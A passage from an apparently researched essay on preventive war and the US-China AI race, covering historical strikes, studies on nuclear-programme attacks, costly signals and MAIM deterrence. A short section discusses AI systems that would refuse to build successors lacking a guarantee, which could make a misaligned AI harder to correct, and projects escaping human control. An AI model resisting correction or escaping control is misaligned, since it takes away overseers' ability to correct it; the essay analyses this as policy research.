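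Whether this was a preventive war is also debatable. Japan had been trying to conquer China since 1937 and wanted the oil of the Dutch East Indies partly for that purpose. The embargo set a tighter deadline than American shipbuilding did, and Japan might have ended it by withdrawing its troops. But Japan's rulers thought withdrawal would reduce the country to a second-rate power that had to accept whatever the Americans demanded next, much like the bad peace in Fearon's model.

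Japan's rulers went to war in 1941 to avoid subordination to the United States, which proved far better for Japan than the war. About three million Japanese people died in the war, and the United States occupied the country until 1952. Japan has depended on American military protection ever since, and by the late 1960s it had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world. Its rulers could not have known in 1941 that subordination would turn out so well, and the Americans might have treated an undefeated Japan differently.

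### What the statistics add

Famous cases can mislead, so some political scientists have looked for patterns across many cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the known instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do this if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests conflicted. The paper found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation deterred attackers.

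In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and reproduced their result for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. That implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is very uncertain.

The finding about retaliation is weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China, because the targets in the study had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is also hard to reconcile with individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. The study may obscure the effect of such fears by combining attacks with plans for attacks, since fear of retaliation could stop a government from carrying out a plan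 without stopping it from making one.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the preventive motive more directly. Most earlier studies measured how power had changed, but the theory is about what governments expect. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and used the forecasts to estimate its future chance of winning a war against each of the others. When one state's chance of beating another was forecast to rise, the other was more likely to start a war. This supports the basic logic of the now-or-never argument, but a statistical forecast is only a stand-in for what a government believed, and a higher risk of war can still be low.

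Expected power shifts may matter less as a cause of war than hidden ones. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Debs and Monteiro point out that a state has to choose to build a weapon. If everyone can see the choice, a state that knows its rival would attack won't start building, so there is no war. If it can build in secret, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

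Suppose a country's secret weapon would do its rival 10 units of harm, and attacking to stop it would do the rival 2. If the attack has an even chance of working, it is worthwhile once the rival thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the programme exists. If the attack is sure to work, the threshold falls to 20%, at which point four out of five attacks would hit a country with no programme. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. American inspectors later searched the country and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

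AI could make this kind of suspicion more common. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A government can photograph a rival's data centres from space, but it can't tell that way how good the AI inside them is.

### Ending a programme, delaying it or hiding it

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. Many people treat this as the model of a successful preventive strike, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it delayed the Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that the strike caused no substantial delay.

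The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its potential output ranged from 1 kg a year (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel), and even the most sophisticated bomb design would have needed about 5 kg. Iraq would also have had to hide the work. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. The extra fuel consumption would have alerted France, which supplied the fuel and could have stopped doing so.

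After the attack, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret programme. It grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that international inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. Soviet KGB advisers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

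Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the best defender of the strike, replies that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. In his view, losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder to make. Reiter answers that Iraq was making progress with uranium. It had one working centrifuge in 1990 and plans for 1,000, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that it could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

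Reiter's argument that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb is stronger than his suggestion that the attack sped the programme up. Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and a long war with Iran gave him another reason to spend more. But the attack clearly helped to move the programme out of sight. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed stopped the programme, and Israel couldn't have planned on them in 1981. If the strike did gain time, that time was valuable in large part because Iraq chose to invade Kuwait.

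Other attacks have had modest results too. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime ones caused only short delays. Wartime attacks did worse because they often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important plants were. The most successful attackers struck long before a threat was imminent, when their legal justification was weakest. A government that waits for better evidence therefore gives up some of its chance of success.

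In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these lessons to Iran. They counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, the Israeli attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, both against countries Israel had already fought. Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, so they thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its plants, might have secret ones, and had scientists who could rebuild them.

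Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, after the two countries had already exchanged missile strikes, and the United States joined with bunker-busting bombs. President Trump said that Iran's nuclear programme had been "obliterated". The Union of Concerned Scientists cites press reports of a classified American intelligence assessment that put the delay at perhaps only a few months. However, the Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that had been operating.

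Before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been inspecting Iran's facilities almost daily. By November 2026, its inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, says this could be enough for up to ten bombs (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). The agency also doesn't know exactly where one enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Its inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

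None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, and Grossi says the agency can't tell. But the United States and Israel didn't treat the matter as settled. They went to war with Iran again in late February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, and Trump again said the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb. Debs and Monteiro's argument helps explain why one attack might lead to another. An attack gives the target a reason to hide what is left, and the attacker then has to judge a programme it can no longer see. Sabotaging a rival's AI programme could have the same effect, especially if the rival responded by moving its best systems into secret military facilities.

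### Judging a window from inside it

The governments in these cases were better at predicting that power would shift than when it would shift or what would follow. American intelligence expected both the Soviet and the Chinese bombs later than they came, so officials had less time than they thought. But the worst fears about what those countries would do with the bomb did not come true. A country behind in AI that learned from both mistakes would expect its window for stopping the leader to close sooner than its analysts said, which is a reason to act earlier. But it would also expect the consequences of missing that window to be less terrible than its generals said, which is a reason not to act at all.

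Moltke and the Japanese planners also thought much more about how their countries' positions would decline than about how an attack would end. A government can't tell from a forecast of decline whether using force would improve its position. To judge that, it needs separate estimates of whether the attack would work, who else would join the war, and what it would do if the rival recovered.

The historical record is biased towards well-documented crises. Historians study 1914 and 1941 because enormous wars followed, and they pay less attention to governments that expected to fall behind and did nothing, as Britain did when the United States overtook it. This makes closing windows look more dangerous than they usually are. Secrecy can make them look less dangerous, because a government that planned an attack and dropped the idea may never admit it, and statistical studies can include only the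 plans that came to light. Many of the American documents are public, yet *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theorists nor historians have fully explained some of the most important choices presidents made about nuclear weapons.

The nuclear cases also mostly involve leaders, the United States and Israel, that had a military advantage and wanted to keep it. Weak states rarely have the option of a preventive attack. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which might have felt threatened by a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities on its own. A bomb would also have helped most of the targets deter an attack rather than dominate the attacker. The closest precedents for a follower that fears permanent dominance are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, which both attacked and lost. Neither had to consider a nuclear-armed opponent when it decided to attack.

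## Whether states would act on the fear, and what could reduce it

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would risk far more by attacking first than Germany or Japan did. Nobody has yet started a war over AI. Forecasts of one rest almost entirely on argument, and they vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme, and Burdette and Demelash, who think preventive war is unlikely, at the low extreme.

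### Forecasts of an attack

Delaney, unusually, gives numbers, starting with a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, Delaney sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives Delaney's estimate of about 25% that this kind of pressure will restrain American AI. The first two numbers imply a 42% chance that China acts, which leaves about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down.

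Much of the 42% need not involve a war. Delaney would count a hacking campaign that delayed American companies by six months as action, but it would not be the preventive war that Burdette and Demelash thought unlikely. The two forecasts are therefore closer than they look. The remaining disagreement is about which of the follower's fears is stronger. Delaney thinks China could not trust American promises once the usual international pressures no longer constrained the United States, and would take large risks to protect its sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues, who cite Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless".

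In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants the United States to race to superintelligence should expect an attack. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are true, America's rivals understand it too, and will see an American project as a threat to their existence. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions without claiming that either is true, so their conclusion is conditional.

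They consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but that would be very difficult at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare any time for safety. Rivals would also have less reason to attack if they could steal the results, but then the United States would gain no lead.

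Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is fairly weak evidence, because the players knew the game was about a race to a transformative technology, and real officials may not believe they are in one.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the second assumption for this reason. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they note that an attack on a rival's AI programme might not work. But they don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. So their dispute with Katzke and Futerman is largely about what officials will believe and when. Disbelief seems a poor long-term safeguard, because it would probably disappear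 just as the leader began to extend its lead.

The American government's statements and actions are somewhat inconsistent. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", and Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China and "will continue to do so". Yet his administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow such sales to its main rival if it expected chips to decide permanently who would rule the world.

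Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But China's public behaviour doesn't show what its military planners think in private. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated it as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

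In the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in his chapter that AGI could not reliably neutralise them, but a government that wrongly believed it could might still attack. His argument could reduce that risk only if China's generals believed it too.

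Brundage also disagrees with Kreps, who favours a fast and transparent race. He thinks fierce competition makes companies and governments careless about safety and security, and that the pace is dangerous in itself. The volume's editors note that much depends on whether competitors under such pressure would be transparent. If they weren't, the follower would face a fast race without transparency and would have little reason to wait.

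### A threshold visible only in hindsight

Ben knows what a pump looks like, but a follower in AI may have nothing so definite to watch for. Delaney points out that even the start of self-improving AI research would be gradual and fuzzy. The leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and the follower might discover only years later which step had put the leader out of reach.

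A government that is behind in AI might respond by attacking early. If any of the next ten steps could be the last at which an attack would work, and the government can't tell which, then by the time it has clear proof, it will be too late to attack. It would therefore have to act on poor evidence, when it is most likely to be wrong about the threat.

Another government might never act. Suppose dominance arrives in 20 steps, and that each step does the follower 10 units of harm while attacking would do it 20. No single step justifies an attack, even though the 20 steps together do ten times as much harm as an attack would. A careful planner would add up the steps in advance. But officials might have to explain why this month's data centre justifies a war when last month's didn't, and they could easily wait until it was too late.

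Governments are probably less likely to act in calm times, because they usually need a specific event to justify a war. Delaney expects China would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start one, even though the strategic case looks strong. But Delaney notes that an attack on American AI would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

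The leader can't see the threshold either, so it may provoke an attack by accident. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what would make a member state shoot down a Russian aircraft, and Russia is more cautious as a result. The follower could also begin with minor sabotage, which would warn the leader and leave time to negotiate, but only if the leader recognised it as a warning. A company may blame an unexplained failure on its own software, and covert attackers have good reason not to correct the mistake.

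### Making restraint believable

A follower has less reason to attack if it expects the leader to treat it well. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States demonstrate restraint, meaning that it should convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They see this as self-interest, not a concession, because a war with another great power would be extremely costly even for the likely winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

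One way to make such a promise believable is to send a *costly signal*, an action whose cost gives the other side evidence of your intentions or changes what you will later want to do. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, which Ada could use as follows.

| Signal | What Ada might do | When she pays | Does keeping her promise save her anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Burn one of her barns | Now | No |
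| Instalment cost | Arrange to burn a haystack every year | Later | No |
| Tying hands | Swear an oath in front of the whole valley | Later | Yes, she pays only if she breaks it |
| Reducible cost | Leave her horses with a neighbour | Now | Yes, she gets them back |

Ada can't prove that she is decent by burning a barn, because a greedy Ada would burn anything that a decent one would. Suppose that Ada would lose 20 in a war. If she is greedy, she expects to gain 100 from taking Ben's water, and if she is decent, she expects to gain nothing from it. A decent Ada would burn up to 20 to avoid a fight, but a greedy one would burn up to 120, because she also expects to gain the water. Patell and Guest show that instalment costs don't prove decency either.

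An oath can work, but only if Ada would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Ben then doesn't need to know whether she is greedy, since she will keep her word either way. The power-shift problem makes such a large penalty hard to arrange, because a dominant United States would care much less about its reputation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if breaking it benefited them.

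Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement would not depend on voters or reputation. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance, and no government seems likely to send so much abroad. A dominant United States might also try to take the chips back by force, although it would then have to attack the host and the follower at once.

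The more ambitious alternative is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to dominate anyone. For example, the United States might build AI systems that refused to help overthrow foreign governments, whoever gave the order. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. The follower would also have to verify that the systems it inspected behaved this way and that no secret systems existed elsewhere. Even systems that refused as intended might do ordinary research that led to new weapons.

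AI systems would also help build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could make it harder to correct an AI whose goals had gone wrong, and that someone could use the same technique to preserve bad principles indefinitely.

The proposals for the near future are weaker. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Congress could insist on more say over first strikes and covert action. A country behind in AI has some reason to doubt that Congress would be a serious obstacle to such attacks, since the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Some of the measures could cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced new safeguards for AI-designed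 weapons, for example, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

None of these measures would satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would gain permanent dominance and use it ruthlessly. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be less certain, and that a modest reassurance could be enough. In the earlier example of waiting a year, the follower should attack at once if it expected to lose more than about 233, and permanent dominance meant a loss of 333. If it thought there was an even chance that the leader would leave it alone, its expected loss would fall to about 167, and it should wait.

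Restraint also becomes much easier if the follower expects to catch up. The type-shift problem is that a later government may not want to keep its predecessor's promise. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government comes to power and breaks it, the promise has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting 50. It is therefore nearly worthless against permanent dominance, but a follower that needs only ten years to catch up has a better than even chance of getting through them safely. This is probably the most important point in Patell and Guest, because a follower's belief in Permanence then affects how far it can trust the leader, as well as how much it has to lose.

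In their appendix, however, an aggressive leader may fear what will happen if it holds back and the follower catches up. If this fear adds 30 to what a greedy Ada gains by breaking her oath, the penalty for breaking it has to exceed 130 instead of 100. A temporary lead thus shortens the time the leader has to behave, but gives it another reason to misbehave during that time. So Ben should want Ada to believe that she will be safe once he has his own pump.

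### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather stop anyone from gaining such an advantage. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project before it was finished, so no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would also sabotage a project that seemed likely to escape human control. They believe something like MAIM already exists because large AI projects are hard to protect.

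One clear strength of the proposal is that if AI projects stay vulnerable, the follower can still attack them later, so it can wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles. They also want each side to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers.

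Karl Mueller's chapter for Perry World House lists nearly the opposite option, which is to protect AI facilities so well that nobody thinks an attack would succeed. That could work once the protection was in place. But fortifications take years to build, and a follower that saw them going up would know it was running out of time to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think even rumours of such a project could be dangerous.

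Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas under MAIM it would act on its judgement of what a rival's research was about to produce. Hendrycks and colleagues write that any one rival's judgement would be enough. If three rivals each had a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a project had become intolerable, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a needless attack would be about 14% each year and nearly 80% over ten years. Inspections could reduce these figures considerably, but states would have to accept them first.

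Another objection is that the policy could normalise the attacks it is supposed to deter. Delaney observes that governments already treat hacking as a fairly normal part of rivalry, whereas a military strike on another country's civilian AI would be far outside accepted behaviour. The norm against such strikes helps protect AI companies now. MAIM can work only if every state's readiness to sabotage its rivals is common knowledge, and officials who have spent years planning and announcing such attacks may find it easier to order one.

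The strength of this objection depends on what states would do without the policy. Delaney separates the claim that MAIM will happen anyway from the claim that it is a good idea. If governments would sabotage one another's AI anyway, it is better that they have rules and keep data centres away from cities. If most of them would otherwise do nothing, the proposal might prompt them to attack. Delaney's own numbers imply that inaction is slightly more likely, so the objection is strong.

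An actual attack could also destroy the openness that MAIM depends on, much as the bombing of Osirak drove Iraq's nuclear programme into hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will last long enough to give states a reason to accept verification. They don't intend it to last for decades, so the proposal is best judged as a way to gain time.

### Keeping a later chance to catch up

The time would be most useful if the two sides could agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

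The result depends on how much a state values winning. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival did. A belief in permanent dominance raises the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that this value should be low, because the winner might provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They also think that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive an American victory.

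They accept that fear can still make racing rational. If the American government saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China would build one if America didn't, it might go ahead. Verification could reverse that decision by lowering the chance of China building one to below 10%, even if American officials were no more idealistic than before.

Researchers disagree about whether verification is possible. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make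 military AI recognisable. Both views may be right, since an enormous training project could be easy to spot even if the uses of a finished model were not. But Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably allow superintelligence to be built on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement that relied on spotting enormous projects would then stop working.

Shared development would go further, because a follower that was a partner in building superintelligence would not have to catch up. Some writers have proposed an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues expect it to meet some of the same obstacles. They think joint research on AI safety is more achievable, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told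 the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. But safety research alone would do little to reassure a follower that feared subordination, because a well-behaved superintelligence could make the leader more dominant.

A more limited approach is to let the follower keep what it would need to recover, such as chips, published research and access to the leader's models. This makes the leader's promises easier to believe and raises the reversal rate. In the earlier example, a 3% yearly chance of escape halved the expected loss from dominance. Patell and Guest suggest something similar for assets held abroad. If the United States could reclaim them only some years after reaching a certain level of AI, its rivals would have a period of relative safety to work on their own AI or negotiate.

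The leader would have to give up part of its advantage, and governments rarely do that willingly. Tight export controls are meant to preserve the lead, but they also give the follower more reason to think it will never catch up. Looser controls might let the follower catch up, which would remove its fear of dominance but could alarm the leader. Chip sales are also less reassuring than they seem if the leader can stop them at any time. If the United States could cut off sales to China as soon as it pulled ahead, China would have no better chance of recovering than if it had never bought the chips, apart from any it had stockpiled. Having its own chip factories would do much more to convince China that it could safely wait.
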